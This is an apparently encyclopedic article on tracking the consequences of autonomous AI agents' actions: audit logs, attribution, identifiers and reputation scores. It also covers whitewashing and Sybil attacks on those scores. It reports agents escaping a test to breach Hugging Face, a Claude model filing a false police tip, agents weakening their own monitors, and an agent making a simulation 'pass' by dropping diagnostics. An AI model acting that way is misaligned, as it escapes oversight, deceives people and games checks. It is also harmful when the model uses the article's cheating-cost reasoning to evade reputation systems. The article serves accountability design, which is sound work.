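# Consequence tracking ("karma") for autonomous agents in networked systems

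## What consequence tracking is and why it is called karma

Consequence tracking means recording the results of autonomous software agents' actions, attributing each result to particular agents, and letting the record affect how others treat those agents or how developers retrain them. People who build such systems often call the record, or a score based on it, "karma". One example is AgentKarma, a reputation service for agents on the Celo blockchain. An agent can look up another agent's score before paying it or giving it work, and users can review any agent on the network.

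An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. In an LLM agent, a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) chooses the actions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* lists browsing the internet, making purchases and booking travel as typical tasks. Agents can carry out long sequences of actions on their own. In July 2026, agents driven by OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, which no human had individually directed.

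An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In a networked system, many agents, often with different principals, pass data, requests and payments to one another, so a mistake in one place can cause damage in another, which makes it hard to know whom to ask about the mistake. Participants at a closed workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) warned of a "traceability crisis", because work that crosses tools, platforms and companies can hide the person or organisation behind it.

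An outcome is a good or bad event that follows an action, possibly much later and in another part of the network. A record is the stored history of an agent's actions and their outcomes. A reputation score summarizes that record as a number for others to use. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes because of the record: lost access, lost work, a fine, or retraining.

The purchase case, a small invented example, includes all of these. A business buys stock with the help of software agents. Two data agents each report a wrong stock figure, and either error alone would trigger an order that the business does not need. A third agent, the checker, should catch such errors, but it passes both figures and the order goes out. Ten days later, the business discovers a loss of 900 dollars.

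### The loop in five steps

What happens next, if the business tracks consequences, falls into five steps.

1. Record. The system keeps a trace, meaning the ordered log of messages, tool calls and actions from one piece of work, and adds outcomes as people discover them. In the purchase case the trace has to survive for ten days, and someone has to connect the loss with two figures and one approval.
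2. Attribute. A person or an automated method decides which agents the outcome belongs to, and how much of the 900 dollars falls to each.
3. Score. The system combines this outcome with the agent's earlier ones into a number or a label.
4. Respond. Others act on the record or the score. The business might withdraw an agent's access, give its work to a competitor, or have a person review its figures for a while.
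5. Change. The agent behaves differently the next time, because a developer has retrained it, because its memory now holds the episode, or because it takes the likely sanction into account when it plans.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so problems in the log can affect later steps. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) warns that incomplete or alterable logs allow agents to deny actions or obscure who delegated what to whom. Attribution is difficult even with a perfect log. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares it to the credit assignment problem in machine learning, which involves working out which of many earlier decisions deserves credit or blame for a result. A single agent may combine a base model from one company, further training by a second and data from a third, so "the data agent" can itself stand for several parties.

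A response can also leave the agent itself unchanged. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a sanction in which each party that deals with an agent narrows that agent's standing in proportion to a verified breach, and restores it once the agent has made good. The sanction is modeled on a hunting band in which any member, even those of lowest status, could sanction an accomplished hunter named Cephu until he rejoined the band. This is a detailed version of the fourth step. The fifth step remains open. As the paper acknowledges, nobody knows whether signs of disapproval from other agents change what an LLM agent does later.

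*Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives separate names to points along this path. Attribution identifies the system that produced a harm. Feedback is any signal returned to that system. Consequence reception, the paper's own term, is a sanction that lastingly changes the system that will produce future actions. In their view, most discussion of AI governance stops at attribution, some reaches feedback (such as retraining a deployed model on human ratings), and almost none reaches reception.

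Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes a comparable chain for AI in general. It starts when a user delegates a task, continues with a request for an explanation, a response, a debate, a judgement and a sanction, and ends with an update to the AI. Kun separates the update from the sanction because he regards reward and punishment as tools for improving future behaviour. His chain has no score, but it includes a conversation, which the five-step loop lacks. That difference affects whether consequence tracking counts as accountability.

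### Three meanings of "karma"

Writers on agents use "karma" to mean three things and do not always say which they mean. The broadest meaning is a record of an agent's actions and their consequences.

The second meaning comes from web forums. On Slashdot, a technology news site that opened in 1997, moderators mark comments up or down by one point, and these marks count toward the commenter's rating, called karma. Comments from users with high karma start at +2 instead of the usual +1 for registered users, and the site picks moderators at random from active readers with good karma. Reddit keeps a similar tally, as does Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where the agents do the voting. This kind of score reflects what readers thought of a post, so it may not change if someone follows bad advice in the post and loses money a week later.

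In the third meaning, karma is a credit that an agent earns by giving way to others or doing work for them, and then spends to get something it wants. A low balance may therefore belong to an agent that has behaved well and spent what it earned, whereas a low score on a forum usually means that people disliked what the user wrote. Slashdot keeps a user's karma separate from the points that moderators spend. A reader whom the site picks as a moderator typically gets five points to hand out, or fifteen if the reader's karma is "excellent", and unused points expire after three days. Handing out points does not reduce the moderator's own karma.

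None of the three closely matches the Indian doctrine. Karma is the Sanskrit term for intentional action. *Algorithmic Karma in Digital Samsara* (McMahan, 2025) explains that classical accounts describe a justice built into the workings of the cosmos, so nobody has to keep records, as someone must in a tracking system for software. The doctrine also considers intention, whereas a tracking system starts from the outcome. In an interview in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, a speaker gives the example of a thief and a doctor who each slit open someone's stomach, which is the same action with a different karmic result.

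### Why a record falls short of accountability

The word "accountability" began with bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, a scholar of public administration, traces its roots to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Bovens defines accountability in its modern sense as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

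The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The consequences can be fines, dismissal or bad publicity. They can also be rewards, which is partly why Bovens chose the neutral word "consequences". The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose waste and leave it to a parliament to pressure the minister. But Bovens insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

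A log of what an agent did covers part of the first element of this definition. Bovens makes the same point about open government. Publishing information gives forums material to work with, but it does not ensure that any particular forum examines it. Later frameworks for AI, including *No One to Blame* (2026) and *LAAF* (2026), start from his definition. *LAAF* adds the standards against which the forum judges, and holds that the accountability relation exists only when actor, forum, standards, process and implications are all present. In the purchase case, the logs of all three agents might be complete and open to everyone, but there would be no accountability until someone with authority over the agents, or over the companies that supply them, could ask why the checker passed the figures and could act on the answer.

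*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) compares four conceptions of agent accountability, one of which relies on continuous observation of what agents do. The paper argues that for fraud, breach of contract and similar harms, only attribution after the event carries legal force, and that observation alone cannot provide this. The claim covers only actions with legal consequences. For other purposes, observation may be what people need most.

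Questions can also reveal a cause that a score would hide. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, imagine an earthquake relief mission in which robots and drones answer to a human operator. A supply robot gives way to a robot rescuing casualties, takes a longer route, meets an uncharted obstacle and arrives hours late, while the wounded get worse. The operator asks for an explanation, and the robot's path plan accounts for the detour. The operator then asks why the robot did not request a new aerial map. A rule allowed such requests only when the latest map was at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour. A system that only counted late deliveries would have lowered the robot's score without changing the rule.

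In the same story, the operator also orders the drones to map more often by postponing their maintenance checks. A few days later several drones stop working, and the operator has to answer to a supervisor for not consulting a technician. So the forum in one accountability relation can be the actor in the next, and a record attached only to the robots would not show this.

All this is fiction, and Cranefield and Oren offer it as a research agenda. It is disputed whether a real LLM agent can be the actor in Bovens's sense. DeBardeleben thinks current ones cannot. A human operator knows in advance that misconduct may end their career, and this knowledge affects their decisions as they make them. A model has no such standing to lose. In his view, engineers who update a model after an accident are doing engineering, and the real consequences fall on people and organisations. *Governing AI Agents*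 (2025) similarly argues that agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or confinement would deter them.

Kun, by contrast, treats the update as the purpose of accountability, and adds that there is no accountability without sanction. The two positions are closer than they appear, since Kun's forum often questions a developer or a company, and DeBardeleben accepts that organisations can be liable. They disagree about whether changing the component that chose the action counts as holding anyone to account. This matters in practice because retraining the checker may prevent another loss but does not repay the 900 dollars.

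### Rules beforehand and ratings at delivery

Many controls on agents work before the agents act. The Institute for Security and Technology's workshop produced a typical list: narrow permissions, a budget for each run, tools confined to a closed environment, and human sign-off for high-impact actions. DeBardeleben likewise wants a separate process to approve what an agent proposes. Such controls have a great advantage over consequence tracking because they can stop harm, while tracking records a loss only after someone has suffered it.

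The weakness of these controls is that they assess an action only as it looks at the time. An order within the spending limit passes that check even if the stock figures behind it are wrong. The checker in the purchase case is also a control of this kind, and only the later loss shows that it failed. A business that tracks consequences can use that loss to reconsider the checker as well as the two data agents.

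Ratings given at delivery come later than a permission check but are often still too early to judge the results. *SwarmScore* (2026), a draft technical standard that lapsed in September 2026, proposed a real-time score for agents in online marketplaces. The score used how reliably an agent completed browser tasks and its record of escrow transactions, in which a third party holds the payment until the deal is done. These data arrive quickly, are easy to count, and show that the work got done and the money moved. That helps a buyer who has never dealt with the agent, but it doesn't show whether the work was good.

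In DeBardeleben's example, an agent has the job of getting a failed physics simulation to finish. It can do so by loosening a numerical tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic that would have revealed the fault. The job then completes, as the user asked. The error surfaces when a scientist relies on the result, perhaps months later, long after any rating given at delivery has been settled. In the purchase case the problem appears sooner, but a business that rated its agents on the first day would still have had no reason to mark anyone down, because it would have seen two stock figures and a checker's approval.

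## Recording actions and linking them to later outcomes

When the business in the purchase case discovers its loss on the tenth day, it can trace the 900 dollars to particular agents only if the first day's log is detailed enough. Ordinary logs often leave out too much. For example, a payment system may record that a payment went out but not who wanted or approved it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a more detailed format. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

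### From single entries to a graph

In this format, an entry for an action records the agent, the principal it acted for, the time, the action and its target, and the permission the agent used. It also includes a trace identifier shared by all entries from the same piece of work, and a parent identifier that points to the entry that led to this one. For example, if an agent creates a calendar event for a user, the parent identifier points to the user's request.

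The entry should also include the agent's inputs. If a data agent's entry contains only the figure it reported, nobody can tell later whether the agent misread a correct inventory or copied a wrong one. The audit trail in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) stores the parameters of each tool call and the reasoning that led to it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also proposes recording the agent's objectives, permissions and configuration before it starts, and any human approval or override while it runs.

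Permissions can change during a long task, so Kühlewind and Birkholz record each change as a separate entry. For example, a user might at first allow an agent only to read a calendar, then later allow it to edit the calendar too. Reading the entries in order shows what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

Even recording which agent acted can be hard. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop pointed out that current logging practice assumes an identifiable human is behind each online action. Agents often work under shared or borrowed logins, which make it impossible to tell who or what acted, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). Copying or renaming an agent makes it even harder to identify.

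Parent identifiers turn the entries into a graph, in which each entry is a point and each reference to an earlier entry is an arrow. For the purchase case, the graph might contain these entries:

| Entry | Time | Who acted | What happened | Points back to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 0, 9:00 | Stock manager | Asks for a stock check and any necessary order | (none) |
| 2 | Day 0, 9:02 | Data agent A | Reports a wrong figure | 1 |
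| 3 | Day 0, 9:03 | Data agent B | Reports a wrong figure | 1 |
| 4 | Day 0, 9:05 | Checker | Passes both figures | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Day 0, 9:06 | Ordering system | Sends the order to a supplier | 4 |
| 6 | Day 10 | Bookkeeper | Records a loss of 900 dollars | 5 |

The bookkeeper traces the loss back to the order, then to the checker's approval, and then to both stock figures. This requires two arrows from the checker's entry, one to each figure. If entry 4 pointed only to entry 2, the bookkeeper would find data agent A and miss data agent B. An entry for a step that combines several inputs must therefore list them all. The sample entries in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft have room for only one parent, which is enough when each step has a single trigger.

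The graph shows which actions led to the order, but that isn't enough to assign blame, because the path also includes the stock manager's request, which was reasonable.

### What hashes and signatures can show

A log is useful as evidence only if people can tell whether someone has changed it. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different string. To protect a log, the system computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

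hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. If data agent A's developer later corrects the figure in entry 2, the hash of that entry and every hash after it change, so anyone who kept the old last hash can detect the change by comparing it with the new one.

However, someone who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recompute all the later hashes, so an outsider has to hold a copy. Kühlewind and Birkholz use a transparency log for this, a separate register that only allows additions and issues a receipt for each record. Once the business has a receipt, nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed in that form at that time.

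A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed a record. This identifies the agent only if nobody else has the key, so the draft rules out long-lived keys that several agents share. The draft also allows for remote attestation, which provides evidence of what software was running, and how it was configured, at the time of the action.

Signatures and hashes don't show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it. If data agent A signs its wrong figure, the transparency log will preserve the mistake. The log also can't prove that it is complete, because the hashes reveal removed entries but not actions that nobody recorded.

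A second record kept by another party helps reveal omissions. The supplier's system can log each order it receives, and an order with no matching entry in the business's log shows that something is missing. The draft relies on this kind of comparison because it is designed to work without trusting the agent. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, similarly recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and keeping logs where the agent cannot reach them, since some agents have weakened their own monitors.

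A second record also has limits. The supplier can confirm the order but not the stock on the business's shelves. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the systems collude. An attacker can also trick an agent into misusing permissions it really has. Six national cyber agencies warned in May 2026 that the resulting logs "appear legitimate and delay detection", as quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* (2026).

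### Joining a late outcome to an action

Linking the loss to the order was easy in the table because one business recorded both. The 900 dollars might instead first appear in the supplier's books, as a charge for goods that the business cannot return. The order number on the charge leads to the supplier's record of the order. If the ordering system sent its trace identifier with the order, and the supplier stored it, the identifier links that record to the checker and the two data agents.

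Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest sending the identifier, together with the names of the agent and the principal, in a header, a part of a web request that the user normally doesn't see. Every system along the way has to pass these details on, because the link breaks at any system that drops them.

The header can also carry a delegation chain, the list of parties through which authority passed from the user to the agent that acted. In the draft's example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To get a refund, the user must know which agent went wrong. With entries for each handover, an investigator can compare the request each agent received with the one it passed on.

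The airline also has to decide whether to believe the chain, possibly without a prior agreement with the other companies. According to *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a separate IETF draft, each handover should narrow the authority or leave it unchanged, but common access tokens give an outsider no built-in way to verify this over several handovers. Older systems make this harder. When Kühlewind and Birkholz presented their plan on a mailing list, Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies or API keys (fixed passwords for programs).

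Without a shared identifier, investigators have to match records by time and content, which gives a probable link at best. Often the affected organisation doesn't know there is anything to match. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

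The tip claimed to come from someone who might have information, so the police had a record of the event but no sign that an AI had written it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that the police found the submission in the website's records only after meeting the company. No investigator had acted on it because the related email was still in a spam folder. The operator traced this action forward to its effect, whereas the business in the purchase case traces an effect back to the actions.

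Incident reports connect actions to outcomes when the logs do not. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. The practices include channels for outsiders to report problems to the developer and, according to TechRadar, tell the developer to notify affected organisations. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that they apply to a "control incident", the agencies' term for an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the operator's rules or safeguards. A wrong stock figure would probably not count, so the business and its supplier would need their own agreement about whom to tell of ordinary errors like this.

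### How long to keep watching

A system that tracks consequences needs an observation window, which is the period after an action during which outcomes still count. With a seven-day window, all three agents in the purchase case have clean records, because the business discovers the loss on day ten.

A short window also distorts comparisons between agents. Let p be the share of orders that lead to a loss, L the size of each loss, and F(W) the share of losses that people discover within W days. The average loss per order in the record is then

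recorded loss = p × L × F(W)

Suppose two data agents each cause a 900-dollar loss on 10 of every 100 orders, an average of 90 dollars per order. The first agent's losses all appear within a week. Only a fifth of the second agent's do, because its errors affect slow-selling goods. With a seven-day window, the record shows 90 dollars per order for the first agent and 18 for the second. The second agent could cause losses on 40 of every 100 orders and still look better, at 72 dollars per order. A business that chose agents by this record would move its work to the agent whose losses take longer to appear.

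Dividing the recorded loss by F(W) corrects the figure (18 ÷ 0.2 = 90), but this requires knowing F(W), which can be estimated by following a random sample of orders for much longer than the rest. The correction fails if no losses appear within the window, because F(W) is then zero.

Longer windows make it harder to decide how far blame should extend, because more happens between the action and the outcome. The developer may also have replaced the model by then. A reasonable compromise is to publish a provisional score early and revise it as outcomes arrive, with the length of the window depending on the type of work. A week may be enough for a delivery, but the faulty simulation in DeBardeleben's example might need a year.

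The log also has to last at least as long as the window, plus the time it takes to learn of the outcome. TechRadar says companies typically keep audit logs for 90 days. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip 81 days after it arrived. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. At a company with 90-day retention, evidence of the Gemini breaches could have disappeared before anyone knew to look for it.

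### Standards late in 2026

No finished standard covers the whole path from a user's request to a late outcome. Many of the parts exist, including OAuth, a widely used system for granting programs limited access, and W3C Trace Context, which carries identifiers between web services. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on connecting these parts, with the aim of forming a working group. In a mailing-list discussion of the plan, Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups (IETF, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026).

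The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the proposal returned and that the AUDIT session took place at IETF 127 in San Francisco. Such sessions test interest in new work and do not themselves produce a standard. The September version of the architecture was still an individual draft with no formal standing, and its field names were placeholders. At a joint session of two other groups, participants discussed the more basic problem that existing identifiers do not always distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. If a log names only the software, someone reading it cannot tell data agent A from another copy of the same program.

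The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began with agent identity. Its February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, Booth (2026) presented ten principles on NIST's behalf in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update, the principles say that every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and that there should be a tamper-evident record the agent cannot alter. NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

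This work may help a company keep better records of its own agents before it helps two companies link their records. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* points out that the NIST project does not aim to identify or manage outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. The airline in the flight example could well face such an agent.

### What traceability costs

The details that make an outcome traceable can also expose the people the agents serve. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A log of that request reveals far more than a list of the airline websites the traveller visited. If every service stores the same identifier, someone who combines the services' records can follow that person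 from one service to the next.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several protections, which each make tracing harder:

- The shared register can hold only a hash of a conversation, while the content stays with the business. The register still reveals that an interaction took place and when. If the business deletes the content, the hash cannot bring it back.
- Each service can receive a different identifier for the same user. Two services can then no longer match their records directly.
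- A company can replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code when a request leaves its systems. An outside investigator then needs that company's help to find out who was involved, even if the company is the one at fault.

Hashing also hides short values poorly. If a stock figure lies between 0 and 10,000, an outsider can hash every possible value and see which one matches, unless the business adds a secret random string to the figure before hashing it.

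Storage costs depend mostly on how much content the log keeps. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each entry uses two kilobytes for names, times, identifiers and hashes, its log grows by about 7 gigabytes a year. Adding 100 kilobytes of prompts and documents to each entry adds another 365 gigabytes. These sizes are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, it makes sense to keep the small entries for years and delete most of the content sooner. The small entries show that the order came from two figures and an approval, but the business also needs the inputs to find out why the figures were wrong.

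In the purchase case, keeping the inputs for a year makes sense because stock figures reveal little about anyone and the possible losses are large. For the traveller's agent, the same policy would leave a year of medical and career details in a log, mainly to settle an occasional dispute about a ticket. It seems better there to keep the content for a shorter time and encrypt it so that only an agreed auditor can read it, even though some late complaints will then be impossible to resolve.

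## Keeping a record attached to an agent that can be copied, reset or renamed

Suppose the log in the purchase case is complete, and the business gives data agent A a bad mark for its wrong stock figure. A month later, the agent's supplier has moved it to a newer model, runs forty copies for other customers and sells it under another name. Whether the bad mark is still informative depends on what the business attached it to.

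### Five things that can carry a record

A record can belong to a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), to a configured agent (the weights plus instructions, tools and memory), to one running instance, to an account, or to the principal.

| Carrier | What a bad outcome suggests | How to escape the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Other agents on this model may make the same error | Switch to another model |
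| Configured agent | The same setup may fail again on similar work | Change a part and call the result a new agent |
| Running instance | Something went wrong in this session | End the session |
| Account | Whoever controls the account may do it again | Open another account |
| Principal | This person or company chooses or supervises agents badly | Act through a new company or another person |

A record attached to the weights is useful because copies of a model tend to fail on the same tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents on the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Both failed on 90% of the 2,418 missions where at least one did. The pattern also appeared when neither agent could see the other's output, so agents passing mistakes to each other cannot fully explain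 it.

Hard tasks probably explain part of the overlap, since agents on models from different companies also failed together more often than expected by chance. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model observing the same teammate were all wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, depending on the model.

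If both data agents run on one model, A's wrong figure is a reason to check B, and agreement between them is weak evidence that a figure is right. But a bad record attached to the model's weights works better as a warning than as a penalty, because it also counts against suppliers who gave the same model better tools and clearer instructions.

A record attached to the configured agent is a better guide to future behaviour, because the agent includes the instructions and tools that may have caused the error. But its parts change. Ada, an agent described in *Measuring What Persists* (2026), runs on Claude Sonnet, but its identity comes from stored memories and a document with eleven values, which the system adds to its prompts. Its developers could replace the model and keep everything else, but Ada's old score would then describe a model that no longer makes the decisions. *Identity Is More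 Than Recall* (2026) likewise separates an agent's identity, memory and procedures from the model and the host computer, which it treats as replaceable.

When an agent's model is updated, a good score can hide new faults if the whole record carries over, but a supplier can erase a bad record if each update starts a new one. A compromise is to carry over old outcomes at a reduced weight. Suppose the old version caused losses on 50 of 1,000 orders, and the new one has handled 20 orders without a loss. A new record would show a loss rate of 0%. Counting each old order as a tenth of an order gives 5 losses in 120 orders, or about 4.2%. Once the new version has handled 400 orders without a loss, the rate falls to 1%, compared with 3.6% if old orders counted in full. The right weight depends on how much the update changed the agent, which the business could test by giving the new version some old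 tasks.

A running instance is usually too short-lived for its own record to be useful. It may fail because of an unusual conversation, or because an attacker planted instructions in a document it read. Sub-agents, which another agent creates to do part of a task, may exist for only a minute. It makes more sense to attribute their outcomes to the agent that created them, but ordinary access systems don't always allow this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token cannot link a sub-agent's activities to its creator, or one agent's activities across different services.

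### Identifiers for copies and sub-agents

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifiers that would make such links possible. They compare them to the tail number of an aircraft, which leads to the maintenance history of that particular plane as well as to information about its type. Each identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, which in their scheme is roughly one chat session. The company running the system assigns identifiers by rules like these:

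- A saved session that a user reopens keeps its identifier, because its earlier incidents and instructions still matter.
- If a user regenerates an answer and continues both versions of the conversation, each branch gets a new identifier linked to the original.
- An agent built from several instances gets its own identifier, with links to its parts.
- A model that a customer has trained further gets a new system identifier linked to the old one.

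The links let people keep records at several levels at once. An incident can count against one instance, one user, one version of a system or all its versions. In one example from Chan and colleagues, an agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each caller's identifier, and investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

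An identifier must also work in every system where the record is needed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are meaningful within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which systems anywhere on the internet can refer to. With only local identifiers, data agent A could leave its bad record behind by moving to another marketplace. Some descriptions, such as a model's name, narrow down which agent is meant but don't identify it uniquely, because several agents can share them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls these partial identifiers.

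The scheme has gaps. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session that has no link to the first. An attacker can present someone else's identifier unless the system ties it securely to the agent's output. People who run models on their own computers have no company to issue identifiers. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They would still let agents without identifiers use services, though those agents might face limits on how much they can do.

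### Whitewashing and the cost to newcomers

Identifiers help little against whitewashing, in which an agent drops an identity with a bad record and starts again under a new one, if new identifiers are freely available. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem among people on the early internet. It describes a woman who told invented stories in an online support group for eating disorders. After the members found her out, she appeared in other groups with new stories.

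In their model, strangers meet in pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

If nobody can change names, players can deter cheating by refusing to cooperate with anyone who recently cheated. If players can change names freely, a cheater can take a new name and look like a newcomer in the next round. To deter this, players have to treat newcomers worse than established players, even though most newcomers have done nothing wrong.

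Friedman and Resnick call their solution "paying your dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it. In a large population where nobody makes mistakes, the share of such meetings in which this must happen is

q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

The formula sets the gain from cheating once equal to the expected loss from starting over. Cheating once gains a player 1 point. A player who starts over loses an expected q(2 − α) points in the next round, from being mistreated as a newcomer and being unable to mistreat other newcomers. This loss occurs only if the player is still there, which has probability 1 − α. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings.

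The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. The loss is about 5% when a tenth of the players leave each round and 11% when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large population with occasional mistakes. Players could spare newcomers by agreeing that everyone stops cooperating after a single cheat, but then one accidental cheat would end all cooperation.

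In practice, the dues newcomers face are often milder. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers to an online market for trading cards had to send their card first. For software agents, the formula suggests keeping turnover low, because if each short-lived sub-agent needed its own reputation, a large share of the participants would always be newcomers. An LLM agent may not weigh these drawbacks itself, but the company running it can.

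### When cheating pays

The same reasoning puts a price on a good name. Suppose a data agent with a good score earns 2 dollars more per job than a newcomer, and a new identity needs 50 jobs to rebuild that score. Starting over costs 100 dollars in lost earnings plus c, the cost of the new identity. Without discounting (that is, counting later earnings at full value), a cheat that brings in G dollars pays if

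G > 2 × 50 + c

If a new identity costs 5 dollars, the threshold is 105 dollars. If a supplier paid the operator of data agent A 150 dollars to report too little stock, the operator would make a net gain of 45 dollars.

The true threshold may be lower:

- If the extra pay returns gradually as the score recovers, the lost earnings are closer to 50 dollars than 100.
- An operator who plans only 20 more jobs has at most 40 dollars of extra earnings to lose.
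- If only half of all cheats come to light, the expected cost of cheating also halves.
- Fake jobs can replace real ones. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that fabricating a reputation in one blockchain registry cost less than six cents.

A good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat. In the model in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), a better and longer record attracts more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. The model treats the average score and the depth of the record behind it as separate quantities. An agent that cheats and keeps its name lowers its score but keeps much of the record's depth, while an agent that takes a new name loses both. An agent with a long record may therefore prefer to keep its name and accept one bad rating, particularly if the score changes slowly.

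### One party behind many names

A whitewasher uses identities one after another. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities at the same time to raise its own rating or outvote others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many identities, which then endorse one another. A second agent checking the first agent's reputation sees what looks like praise from many independent parties.

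The attack also defeats redundancy, the practice of using several sources so that one failure does less damage. The business in the purchase case might hire two data agents so it can compare their figures, but the comparison is of little use if one company secretly runs both.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked how a computer could tell such identities apart using only the messages it receives. One way is to give every identity a task that a single party could not do many times over, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved that this has severe limits when no trusted authority vouches for anyone:

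- A party with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present 1,000 identities. Making the puzzle harder would exclude the weakest participant.
- If the tests take place at different times, one party can present any number of identities, because it can reuse the same computer for each test.
- If members can admit newcomers by vouching for them, enough dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of false identities.

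Tests and vouching work only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest or faulty ones. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network. They look no easier to meet for agents, since one company can rent far more computing power than a small business owns.

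A system can still limit what false identities gain. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a service provider by following payments outward from the part of the network that a buyer already trusts, so false identities that only pay one another have no connection to it. The paper uses 66 million agent payments made over 157 days to simulate attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of everything those buyers spent, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method based on similarity.

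These payments averaged only about 9 cents, so the result may not hold for purchases like the one in the running example. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a related idea to payment decisions. In its scheme, creating more identities cannot increase the total trust that honest agents extend to an attacker's part of the network. Both approaches put an honest newcomer at a disadvantage, because it has few links to anyone the buyer trusts. This disadvantage is a form of the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model.

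### Making identities costly to replace

The simplest remedy is an entry fee. In the example above, a fee of 400 dollars on top of the other 5 raises the threshold for a profitable cheat from 105 to 505 dollars. But an honest newcomer then needs 200 jobs at the higher rate to recover the fee, and a newcomer that expects to do only 30 jobs will stay away.

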